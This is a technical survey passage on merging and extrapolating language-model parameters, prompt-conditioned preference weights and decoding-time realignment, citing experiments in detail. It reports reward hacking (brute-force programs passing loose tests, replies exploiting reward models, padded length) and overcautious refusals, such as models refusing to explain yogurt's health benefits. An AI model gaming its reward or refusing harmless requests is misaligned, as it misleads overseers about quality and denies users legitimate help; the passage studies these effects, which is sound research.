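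Drift may be less of an obstacle if each layer combines the specialists in its own way. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) chooses each layer's parameters so that the layer's outputs match each specialist's as closely as possible on text that specialist wrote. For linear layers, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. The method also removes the single-coefficient restriction that caused the loss in the quadratic proof. The fused model was close to each of the two specialists and more accurate on average than either.

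Degenerate text affected even this method. A few of the specialists' answers were stuck in loops, and these were so long that they supplied a large share of the tokens used to fit the layers. The fused model matched its maths specialist on hard problems only after the researchers removed those answers. If a merging method learns from the specialists' answers, one specialist's broken outputs can harm the merged model even at settings far from that specialist's corner.

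## What happens when parameters are extrapolated past the trained models?

A merged model of two specialists, A and B, has the parameters

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ_A + aθ_B,

where a is the merging coefficient on B. Values of a between 0 and 1 interpolate between the specialists. At a = 1.5 the coefficients are −0.5 and 1.5, and the merged model lies beyond B, half as far from B as A is. At a = −0.5 it lies equally far beyond A. Producing either model takes simple arithmetic and no training, so extrapolation is a tempting way to get more of a behaviour than a specialist has.

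In the quadratic theory behind rewarded soups, if both rewards fall equally steeply around their own specialists, the extrapolated parameters θ(1.5) maximise −0.5r_A + 1.5r_B, a preference weighting outside the simplex. But the theory treats B as the best possible model for r_B, so moving past it lowers r_B a little and r_A a lot. Extrapolation can improve r_B only if B's training stopped before r_B reached its maximum.

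### Why short steps can work and long ones fail

Let f(θ) be any measure of quality, let d = θ_B − θ_A, and let s = a − 1 be the step past B. For a small step,

f(θ_B + s·d) ≈ f(θ_B) + s·g,

where g is the slope of f along d at B (the gradient of f multiplied by d). If quality was still rising when the path reached B, g is positive and a short step improves the model. This is plausible for many specialists, since a KL penalty or a limited training budget can stop them short of their peak.

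This first-order estimate ignores curvature. Including it gives

f(θ_B + s·d) ≈ f(θ_B) + s·g − ½s²h,

where h is positive if the path bends downwards. The benefit grows with s and the harm with s², so quality peaks at s = g/h, and the gain is gone at twice that step. Suppose A scores 4, B scores 8, g is 2 and h is 4.

| a | First-order estimate | Estimate with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
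| 1.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | −4 |

Extrapolation offers no gain on some properties, such as finishing answers in the right format when both specialists almost always do so. A quadratic that fits both specialists must then have the same value at a = 0 and a = 1, so the loss outside that interval is proportional to a(a − 1). This is 0.75 at a = 1.5, 2 at a = 2 and 6 at a = 3, so doubling a from 1.5 to 3 multiplies the loss by eight. It is also 0.75 at a = −0.5, because the loss is the same at equal distances past either specialist.

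Linear mode connectivity sets a minimum score for interpolated models but only a maximum for extrapolated ones. At a = 1.5, B is a weighted average of A and the extrapolated model, with weights of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on the extrapolated model. If the condition holds between those two models, B's score of 8 must be at least a third of A's score of 4 plus two thirds of the extrapolated model's score. The extrapolated model can therefore score at most 10, but it could score far lower without violating the condition.

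### Programs that are correct but slow

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation in both directions on competitive programming, where a program must give correct answers within time and memory limits. A reward that checks only small inputs can be hacked by a brute-force program that passes those tests but is too slow for large inputs.

They used six rewards. Five give a program 1 point if it passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise, with k from 2 to 6. The sixth requires the program to pass all the tests. They trained a separate model for each reward, from the same starting point and without a KL penalty. They did this with CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. CWM worked in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and "agentic coding", in which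 it could run commands in a terminal.

They then ran every model's programs on the full tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and gave each submission one of four labels:

- correct, if it passed every test;
- resource-limit failure, if it ran out of time or memory;
- correctness failure, if it gave a wrong answer or crashed;
- format error, if the software could not parse the output.

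Training on stricter tests mostly replaced resource-limit failures with correctness failures. When the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned without tools after training on inputs of up to 1,000 characters, 17.3% of its submissions on hard problems exceeded resource limits and 37.5% were incorrect. After training on all tests, these rates were 8.7% and 49.0%. The share of hard problems solved stayed about the same.

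In one hard problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid and the program must report where each bar lands. After several failed ideas, the model trained on the loosest tests submitted a direct simulation and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on every test tried a segment tree, a data structure that speeds up repeated queries, and failed all five times.

A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, so Zheng, Chambon and colleagues reran the resource-limit failures with a time limit 100 times as long. Between 16% and 40% passed every test, and a language model judged most of the rest. In total, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be correctness failures, depending on the setting, but the trade-off between speed and correctness remained.

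### Where the programs stop being readable

The model trained on loose tests is at a = 0 and the one trained on strict tests is at a = 1, so values outside this range are extrapolated. With the Python tool, the solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat for a between −0.5 and 1.5. As a increased across that interval, resource-limit failures kept falling and correctness failures kept rising, including at the extrapolated values. Further out, the solve rate dropped because format errors rose sharply, mostly from the model running out of tokens.

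An answer that no software can parse is degenerate, whatever balance between speed and correctness the user wanted. However, a format error does not identify its cause, because a model can produce one by getting stuck in a loop or by running out of tokens while still reasoning sensibly. A larger token budget would help only in the second case.

The quadratic argument predicts this pattern. Format errors were not a large problem for either trained model, so extrapolating in either direction could do little to reduce them, and errors appeared at both ends. The real curves are less symmetrical than a quadratic, though. The 7-billion-parameter model had a narrower usable range, particularly on the loose side, where format errors dominated below a = −1. They became dominant sooner on hard problems than on medium ones. Among the larger models, agentic coding followed the trade-off most closely,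 while reasoning without tools gave more scattered results and broke down earlier.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues propose extrapolation as a remedy for reward hacking. A developer would train one model on a loose reward to exaggerate the hack, train another on a strict reward, and extrapolate from the first model's parameters past the second's to suppress the hack further. In their experiments, this reduced the number of slow programs but produced more wrong answers. Extrapolation might work better on a reward hack without this trade-off, but they tested only programming.

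The correct programs also became faster. At a = 2, on the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict and the extrapolated model solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times faster on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The speed-up was 1.30 on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. A language model compared the faster programs with the slower ones and classified 47.9% of the improvements as due to better algorithms or data structures. But the speed comparison leaves out every problem that the extrapolated model failed to solve, and a = 2 is outside the range in which the solve rate stayed flat with the Python tool.

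Although the overall solve rate is flat, results on many individual problems vary across values of a. Of the 123 hard problems, models solved 24.4% at every value of a, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% on only part of the range.

Chance could account for some of this. Each model made ten attempts per problem. If one success counts as solving it, a problem with a constant 10% success rate has a 65% chance of being solved at any one setting but less than a 1% chance of being solved at all eleven, so it would nearly always be among the 47.2% even if a had no effect on it. But changing a must also have had a real effect. Of the problems solved at either of two neighbouring settings, more than 80% were solved at both, compared with only about 55% for the most distant settings. With chance alone, distant settings would overlap as much as neighbouring ones.

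Developers can use these differences by running several models on the same problem. The interpolated models together solved 79 of the hard problems, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88. The best pool of five models, which included extrapolated ones, solved 3.3% more than the best single model when each had a total of 250 attempts per problem. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues chose that pool using the same problems they tested it on, so the figure is optimistic.

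The usable range was narrower in another experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model. One of its two trained models was better at solving a problem on the first attempt, and the other had been trained to solve it at least once in eight attempts. Interpolating between them gave a smooth trade-off, but the models extrapolated to a = −0.5 and a = 1.5 got worse at solving a problem both on the first attempt and within 100 attempts. Smooth interpolation therefore does not guarantee that extrapolation will work equally well.

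Extrapolation may also move many parameters that have little to do with the intended change. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the parameters of the loose and strict models differed by almost the same amount in each of the 64 layers. Yet swapping only the middle 32 layers reproduced the whole change in behaviour, while swapping the first 16 and last 16 layers had almost no effect. Multiplying the changes in those outer layers by a large coefficient could still do damage, but the swaps did not test this.

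### The best step depends on the pair of models

This kind of extrapolation goes back to ExPO. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) justified the method with the first-order expansion in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. In ExPO, A is a model fine-tuned on example responses, and B is the same model after preference training. ExPO aims to produce a better model than B without more training, so it has no user-chosen preference weight. They tried several values of the step s and kept the one with the highest average score from a held-out reward model.

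For twelve publicly released models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best step was between 0.1 and 0.5, so *a* was between 1.1 and 1.5. For seven of them, the best step was 0.5, the largest that Zheng, Wang and colleagues tried on these models, so a longer step might have been better.

Part of the gains came from longer responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from a reference model, the largest increase in win rate was from 36.1% to 46.2%. After correction for GPT-4's preference for long responses, the same model's win rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%. On school maths problems, one model's score rose from 14.0% to 28.3%, while another's fell from 67.3% to 59.6%.

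The best step varied much more across versions of B trained on different amounts of preference data. The scores in the table come from the same held-out reward model.

| Share of data used | Best step s | Score of B | Score after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.59 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 |

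The step s is a multiple of the distance between A and B, and training on 5% of the data probably moved the model very little, so a step of 25 is less extreme than it looks. If that distance grew in proportion to the data, all five of the best models would be between 0.6 and 1.3 times as far from A as the fully trained model is, even though a ranges from 1.3 to 26. This is a rough calculation, because the published results do not include the distances. Still, it shows why a developer should not assume that a limit such as a = 1.5 applies to a different pair of models.

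Long steps also made responses more padded. In the training data, preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. When B had been trained on 40% of the data, even a very small step made its responses much longer. The best scores usually came with responses of 500 to 600 tokens. Zheng, Wang and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to use length as a shortcut and that extrapolation exaggerated this. They generated the responses with mild penalties on repeated tokens, which could have hidden some loops.

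ExPO failed when B was not the product of suitable further training of A. Extrapolating from one Mistral chat model past another built on a different base model easily caused collapse, probably because no path of good models connected their parameters. Extrapolating from a base model past its fine-tuned version made the responses worse, since fine-tuning on examples does not necessarily move a model towards what people prefer. Extrapolation also brought no improvement for pairs of chat models that developers had trained separately from the same base. In those cases B may be better than A, but quality could have peaked between them and already be falling at B.

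### Continuing a training run without training

Instead of using two finished models, a developer can extrapolate from the early steps of one training run. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, did this for reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a method called RELEX. For each block of parameters, it works as follows:

1. Record how the parameters have changed from the starting model at each of the first steps.
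2. Find the single direction that accounts for most of this change (a rank-1 approximation).
3. Fit a straight line to the distance moved along that direction at each step.
4. Extend the line to a later step, and add the predicted change to the starting model.

RELEX used 75 training steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the model at step 500. The predicted model scored 71.6% on the MATH benchmark, and the model trained for 500 steps scored 71.5%.

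The predicted parameters were much less accurate than this suggests. At step 100, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the real one and was 1.26 times as long. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.35 and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one. When Wei and colleagues instead fitted a single direction to all 500 steps, the similarity reached 0.91. So one direction can describe most of the run, but extrapolating from the first 75 steps did not find it.

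The accuracy may have held up because the prediction moved about 95% of the right distance along the real direction of training (2.70 × 0.35 ≈ 0.95). It also moved in a perpendicular direction, by about 2.5 times the length of the real change, but this apparently did little harm on maths problems. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over many blocks of parameters.

The errors did matter at later predicted steps. The table shows MATH accuracy at those steps for runs in which Wei and colleagues observed 50 or 125 steps.

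| Qwen model | Accuracy before training | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.2% | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.2% | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| 4 billion | 64.0% | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| 4 billion | 64.0% | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| 8 billion | 73.9% | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| 8 billion | 73.9% | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

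With 50 observed steps, the 8-billion-parameter model was still well above its starting accuracy at step 500 but far below it at step 1,000. Observing 125 steps prevented this collapse, but in the 4-billion-parameter model, observing more steps made the collapse worse. Neither a larger model nor a longer observation period reliably extended the usable range. A developer who tested only up to step 500 would have had little warning, because accuracy fell only slightly between steps 400 and 500 in the two runs that later collapsed most. It went from 86.2% to 84.7% in the 8-billion-parameter model with 50 observed steps, and from 84.9% to 83.7% in the 4-billion-parameter model with 125.

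Wei and colleagues also replaced the straight line with a cubic curve, which changed the predicted distance but not the direction. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 75 observed steps, accuracy fell to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300, so extrapolating too far can fail even in a good direction. Outputs with almost no correct answers are probably degenerate, although accuracy alone cannot confirm this.

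### Corners that need negative coefficients

A user can cause extrapolation without asking for anything unusual. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, merge models that each learned from a mixture of rewards instead of from one reward alone. With two objectives, one model trains at preference weights of (m, 1 − m) and the other at (1 − m, m), where m is above 0.5. For a user who gives the first objective a weight of w, the method finds the combination of these two settings that equals (w, 1 − w). The first model's merging coefficient is then

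λ₁ = (w − 1 + m) / (2m − 1),

and the second model's is 1 − λ₁.

If the models were trained at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a user who chooses (1, 0) gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75. These give the requested first weight, since 1.75 × 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 1. So a valid preference weight, at a corner of the simplex, requires parameters well outside the range between the trained models. The method section describes no step that clips or rescales the coefficients after this inversion.

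Xie and colleagues trained briefly at three values of m before choosing one. The last column of the table shows how random training errors change at a corner. If the two models have independent errors of equal size, the merged model's error is √(λ₁² + λ₂²) times as large as either model's.

| m | Coefficients at (1, 0) | Weights w that need extrapolation | Error multiplier at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
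| 0.6 | 3 and −2 | below 0.4 or above 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.75 and −0.75 | below 0.3 or above 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 and −0.33 | below 0.2 or above 0.8 | 1.4 |

Equal coefficients of 0.5 give an error multiplier of 0.71 because averaging cancels part of the errors, but the same errors grow at the corners. When m is 0.7, six of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 need a negative coefficient, so extrapolation is more common than interpolation.

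These coefficients are less extreme than they look, because models trained on mixed rewards should be closer together than specialists are. In the quadratic theory with equally steep rewards, the mixed-reward models at m = 0.7 are 40% as far apart as the specialists, and the extrapolated model has exactly the specialist's parameters.

When the rewards differ in steepness, it misses. Xie and colleagues illustrate their method with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

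r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

At equal weights, the best point is (2, −0.6). A rewarded soup gives (2, 0), where the weighted reward is 0.9 points lower. Merging models trained at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives about (2, −0.58), with almost no loss.

The same formula does worse than a rewarded soup at the corner where r₁ has all the weight. The best point there is (1, 1), which is the specialist that the soup would use. The coefficients of 3 and −2 instead give about (1, 0.06), which scores 0.87 points lower. In this example, the method gains as much in the middle of the range as it loses at that corner.

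The method has another extrapolation step, taken from ExPO. After merging, it moves the merged model further from the starting model by 0.1 to 0.5 times the distance between them, choosing the step on validation data. With m = 0.7 and a step of 0.5, preference weights of (1, 0) give coefficients of 2.625 and −1.125 on the two trained models and −0.5 on the starting model.

The method outperformed a rewarded soup when trading off helpfulness against harmlessness. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, its hypervolume was 1.24, compared with 1.06 for the soup (higher is better), and its front contained eleven points. This suggests that coefficients above 1 do not necessarily break a model. These scores came from the training rewards. There is better evidence of quality from a question-answering task, where GPT-4 also preferred the method's answers to those of a rewarded soup at various weights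 for factuality and relevance.

Developers can avoid negative coefficients by using the user's weights as the coefficients. When Xie and colleagues tested this on the question-answering task, it did worse than a rewarded soup on the factuality and completeness pair, slightly better on the other two pairs of objectives, and worse than their full method on all three. It also limits the user's choice. At (1, 0), the merged model is the one trained at (m, 1 − m), so the second objective always has some influence.

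## What happens when a prompt requests weights or scores that training did not cover?

A conditioned model receives the user's setting as text, not as a merging coefficient that can be pushed past 1. A request for "150% helpful" therefore doesn't scale anything by 1.5, and its effect depends on what the model learned to do with similar text. Typically, when such a request fails, the model still writes fluently but changing the number no longer affects the output.

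### Weights and target scores

A number in the prompt can be a relative weight or a target score. "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" gives relative weights, which set how much each objective counts but not how harmless the reply should be. Lee and colleagues train on such prompts with reinforcement learning, using the weighted sum of the scores as the reward.

A target score specifies the desired result directly. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using target scores as an alternative to reinforcement learning that leaves the user in control. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, a model first learns from human ratings to predict attributes such as helpfulness, then labels a large set of existing responses. The language model learns to reproduce each response with its labels in the prompt. Afterwards, a user can request, for instance, helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1. Rewards-in-Context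 uses reward-model scores in the same way.

At a corner, a weight of 0 on harmlessness means that the model should ignore harmlessness, whereas the lowest possible target score is a request for a harmful reply. Rewards-in-Context converts a weight of 0 into the lowest score in the training data, so a weight of 0 there is more like a negative weight than a true zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could enter harmful targets, and say that this risk affects all conditional training.

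### Targets with no examples behind them

A target above the data's range has no correct answer. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the ideal model of this kind as the distribution of responses y given a prompt x and requested ratings a. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

P(a | x, y) is the probability that response y would receive the ratings a. If the scale stops at 4, no response can receive a 6, so the right-hand side is zero for every y and defines no distribution. The network will still generate text after "helpfulness: 6", but no training example determined what that text would be.

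If a prompt requests a score above 4, the network might continue the trend from 3 to 4 and write something better. However, NVIDIA's guide to SteerLM describes the ratings as categorical labels, and nothing in the training loss requires an unfamiliar label to mean "more than 4". Yang and colleagues argue that using a few discrete levels may limit extrapolation to higher rewards. They write scores to one decimal place and say that their model has "the potential to extrapolate". Their evidence is a positive correlation between requested and obtained scores in models trained on a single reward, but obtained scores could level off near the top and still produce such a correlation.

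A model may miss even a target within the range. *HelpSteer2* notes that the original SteerLM does not explicitly enforce the requested ratings. Its successor, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards the distribution in the formula. This should bring responses to a request for 3 closer to that score, but a request for 6 remains undefined.

### The hardest targets can be in the middle

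Yang and colleagues compared several rules for turning weights into targets. The simplest is linear, with a weight of 0 giving the lowest score in the data and a weight of 1 giving the highest. A curved rule first divides each weight by √(w₁² + w₂²). They chose a rule that sets the target to the highest score for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight. The table shows the targets when both rewards range from −2 to 3.

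| Weights | Straight line | Curved rule | Chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.6 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 |

The straight line produced worse trade-offs than the other two, which performed about equally well. At equal weights, it sets both requested scores to mediocre values, and the training data contain many mediocre responses to imitate.

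The chosen rule has the opposite problem, because at equal weights it sets the target to the best score on both objectives, which few if any responses achieve. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness scores. If two normally distributed scores had that correlation, only about one response in 1,000 would be more than one standard deviation above average on both, compared with one in 40 if they were independent. So equal weights, the safest setting for a model trained on weights, can be the setting that training covered least for a model trained on target scores.

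Yang and colleagues address this shortage with a second round of training. They request the highest score on every objective except one, which gets a random target, and have the model generate 20,000 responses. They then train on the responses that exceed a threshold, typically the 70th percentile, on at least one objective. This improved the trade-offs, although the first round had already produced a reasonable front. The filter also keeps responses that are excellent on one objective and terrible on the other, so it only partly fixes the shortage.

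These results used the same reward models in training and evaluation. When Lee and colleagues rescored the replies with held-out reward models, the trade-offs of Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both datasets, while their own method still performed better. They suggest that a model trained to reproduce particular scores depends heavily on the reward models that produced those scores. A user who requests a harmlessness score of 3 gets a reply that one reward model would score as 3, but people may not consider that reply harmless.

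The same check exposed a fault that affected every method. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. These refusals scored well on the training reward model but poorly on the held-out one. They are well formed but still degenerate, because no reader would want them. They make the comparison on HH-RLHF harder to interpret, and Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails, whose prompts really are harmful, as the cleaner test.

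### Choosing the training weights

A model that reads relative weights needs training prompts that contain them, and developers usually draw these from a Dirichlet distribution. For two objectives, the probability density of a weight w on the first is proportional to

w^(α₁ − 1) · (1 − w)^(α₂ − 1).

With both parameters at 1, every weight is equally likely. Smaller values favour weights near the corners, and larger values favour balanced weights. The table's last column shows how many near-corner prompts would occur in one pass over HH-RLHF's 161,000 training prompts.

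| α₁ and α₂ | Draws between 0.4 and 0.6 | Draws within 0.05 of a corner | Near-corner prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 29% | 46,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 16,000 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.007% | 11 |

With both parameters at 5, the model has almost never seen a request such as "100% humorous".

The best distribution depends on the objectives. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, varied α on two tasks. When the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, a low α produced a model that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. When they were the overall quality and factual support of summaries, a high α made the model's responses cluster around a single trade-off. The best values of α were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

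The best distribution also differed between tasks in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Trading off humour against helpfulness needed weights near the corners, while trading off harmlessness against helpfulness did not. A plausible reason is that a refusal and a full answer are both easy to produce, so the model mainly needs to learn to combine them. A humorous reply may be rarer, and training that always requires the model to be fairly helpful does little to encourage one.

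### Training on the weights that score worst

Average performance is a poor guide to rare settings. Suppose 10% of the training weights are difficult, and one change to the model raises the reward by 1 point on the other 90% and lowers it by 1 point on these. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training favours the change. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, instead adjusts the Dirichlet distribution during training so that it shifts towards weights with low rewards. It starts with both parameters at 1 and repeats four steps:

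1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution, and generate a reply to each.
2. Score each reply on every objective by roughly where it ranks among the eight, and add the ranks together using that prompt's weights.
3. Change each α to α · exp(−η·g), where η is a step size, usually 0.1.
4. Draw weights for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution, and train the model on them.

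The number g estimates how the average score changes as α rises. For objective i, it is the average over the eight replies of

(R − b) · (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]),

where R is the reply's weighted rank, b is the average of R, and E[log wᵢ] is the expected value under the current distribution. If replies with a high weight on humour score below average, g for humour tends to be negative and its α increases. For example, a g of −0.5 raises α by about 5%. If replies near both corners score badly, both parameters tend to fall and later draws move outwards.

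None of the three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried covered all the difficult weights for humour against helpfulness, and MAESTRO did better than all of them. For harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO covered the same range as the balanced distribution, with a better trade-off at every point. Lee and colleagues also compared whole methods on BeaverTails by each method's lowest weighted reward across eleven weights. For harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 0.76, Bone Soups 0.41 and Rewards-in-Context 0.02. These scores are training rewards, and the methods differ in much more than their choice of weights.

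The sampler favors weights with low scores, but a low score can mean either that the model needs more practice or that no model could do better at those weights. When two objectives conflict strongly, even an excellent balanced reply will not rank near the top on both, so the sampler can direct training to balanced weights where there is little left to gain.

### Descriptions of the objectives

MAESTRO's prompt also describes each objective in a sentence. The description of humour specifies brief, casual replies with "quick clarifying questions" or playful asides. Without these descriptions, the method covered less of the range at the extremes, and the front worsened most for humour against helpfulness. The descriptions probably help because they give the model a way to act on an unfamiliar number from the start, which training can then reinforce. With only "Be 100% humor", the model must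 learn by trial and error what the humour classifier rewards.

The descriptions may also explain a success outside the training range. Lee and colleagues took a model trained to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness and changed only the prompt, to request humour and helpfulness. The model covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the starting model given the same prompts. Humour was the only new objective, and the model had already learned that a percentage beside a described objective should change the reply. All the weights were ordinary percentages, so the test does not show how the model would handle unusual numbers.

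### What a model writes when the number has no effect

Lee and colleagues derive what the best model would do if it ignored the weights. The closed-form solution of KL-penalised training still applies, but each preference weight's average during training replaces the weight itself. With any symmetric distribution over two objectives, both averages are 0.5, so the model would answer every request as if the user had chosen equal weights, whether the prompt said 0%, 100% or 150%. Gupta and colleagues' summaries that clustered around one trade-off come close to this case. Their helpful-or-harmless model instead had two behaviours. A model like that would probably treat a request for 150% helpfulness as a request for its helpful behaviour.

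The same solution implies that ignoring the weights keeps a model closer to the reference model, because each reward has a multiplier of 0.5/β, half of what a specialist would get. To compensate, Lee and colleagues halved β, the strength of the KL penalty, and got better trade-offs, which suggests that their model was still partly ignoring the weights. But those runs also allowed more total drift from the reference model, which may account for some of the gain.

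One cause of this failure is training data in which the preferred reply doesn't depend on the weights. Gupta and colleagues' method generates two replies, labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and trains on that label. If the replies score (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4), the first is preferred at every weight, so the model doesn't need the weights to predict the label. If they score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), the preferred reply changes at a weight of 0.5, and the model can learn something about the weights from the label.

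The starting model must therefore already write varied replies. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, its trade-offs stayed bunched together through four passes over the data. Gupta and colleagues obtained well-spread trade-offs with a different model, PaLM 2, and without restricting training to small adapters, so Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their setting and not to the method.

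A model can also be right to give nearly identical replies at different weights. In one summarisation task, MAESTRO's replies barely changed across the weights, but separate models trained for each weight also differed only slightly. The task's two reward models ordered pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues conclude that there was little trade-off to control.

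Fluency is not guaranteed either. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM moved away from the starting model and reached a very large perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. This version labelled and generated its training data differently from the original. High perplexity can reflect unusual text as well as broken text, so this may be an exception, but it is not a clear case of degenerate output.

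### Weights in the prompt of an untrained model

Developers can also write the weights into the prompt of a model that was never trained on them. *MATO* tested this on helpfulness against humour. The replies scored well overall, but the trade-offs were badly spread, so changing a weight did not reliably change the reply to match. The suggested reason is that the preferences' relative importance is hard to infer from a single prompt containing all of them. Models trained on the weights had smooth trade-off fronts and could be controlled more reliably, but they were more prone to reward hacking, in which they exploited the reward models with replies that meant little.

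The method that *MATO* proposes needs no training either. It keeps the prompt that lists every preference and its weight, and also runs the model on a separate prompt for each objective. It then combines the token probabilities from all these runs, and the weights set how much each single-objective run counts. As the reply grows, the method changes these weights to help whichever objective is falling behind:

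new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp( −Sᵢ / τ ).

Sᵢ is a running estimate of how well the reply so far satisfies objective i, and τ, which was 1 in the main experiments, limits the adjustment. The adjustment can work against an extreme request. If a user asks for 95% helpfulness and 5% humour, and Sᵢ reaches 5 for helpfulness and 1 for humour, the new weights are 26% and 74%, although the prompt still states the original ones. At 100% and 0%, the formula leaves the weights unchanged because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A user who moves from 95% to 100% could therefore see a much larger change than they would expect from a five-point increase.

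### Requests for 150% or a negative percentage

Lee and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and *MATO* all evaluate weights from 0 to 1. Their experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about prompts such as "150% helpful" or "−50% harmless", and the likely results must be inferred from how the models learn.

A model could treat 150% as 100%, the nearest setting in its training data. It could respond to the familiar "50" inside "150", or ignore the number and give a balanced reply. These three responses would produce ordinary text. The model could also pad its reply more than at 100%, if it has learned a smooth relation between the number and the length of the reply.

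Less obvious requests can also fall outside the training data. A user might naturally ask for "80% harmless, 80% helpful", but the percentages in every training prompt sum to 100. A weighted sum gives (0.8, 0.8) the same balance as (0.5, 0.5), but a model that reads the weights as text may not treat them the same way. Gupta and colleagues round every weight to one decimal place, which leaves only eleven possible pairs for two objectives. Although a weight of 0.37 lies between 0.3 and 0.4, the model never saw it in training.

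Negative numbers may be the most likely to be misinterpreted, because a model that has seen only positive weights could ignore the minus sign. Someone who wrote "−50% verbose" to get short answers would then get long ones.

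## What happens when token probabilities or activations are pushed too far?

When a program multiplies token probabilities or activations by a number, that number always takes effect, whereas a number in a conditioned model's prompt may not. A large enough multiplier can make the text degenerate.

### One formula behind two decoding rules

A language model writes one token at a time, and each time it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Several models can therefore write a text together if a program combines their distributions at each step and picks the next token from the result.

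The rule for combining them follows from the closed-form solution of KL-penalised training. If the specialist for objective i is optimal, its probability for a response is proportional to p_ref · exp(rᵢ/β). Dividing that probability by p_ref recovers exp(rᵢ/β), up to a constant, without a reward model. Substituting this into the solution for a weighted sum of rewards gives

p ∝ p_ref^(1 − Σwᵢ) · Πᵢ pᵢ^wᵢ.

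Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive this general form. When the weights sum to 1, the reference model drops out, which leaves the product of specialists that Shi and colleagues use in multi-objective decoding. With one aligned model (a model after preference training) and a single weight k, the formula becomes decoding-time realignment:

p ∝ p_ref^(1 − k) · p_aligned^k.

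At k = 0 this is the reference model, and at k = 1 it is the aligned model. Any other k approximates the model that training with a KL penalty of β/k would have produced. If β was 0.1, k = 5 approximates training with a penalty of 0.02. Setting k = 2 corresponds to preference weights of (2, 0).

Both models have to run for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) investigates how to build the same control into a single model.

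### Realignment beyond the aligned model

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested k at 2, 5 and 10 on a T5 model that summarises Reddit posts. They also trained separate models at the matching KL penalties, down to 0.01, and used the language model PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even at k = 10. At some values of k above 1, the realigned model beat the original aligned model, so the original's KL penalty was probably too strong.

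Results were less favourable on a second measure, which counts how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. Here, the gap between realigned and retrained models widened as k grew.

Matching a retrained model doesn't show that a realigned model's outputs are good, because the retrained model may itself be hacking the reward. In another test, the reward depended only on whether a summary had between 40 and 50 tokens. As k increased, both realigned and retrained models produced more summaries in that range, but PaLM 2 rated the summaries as worse.

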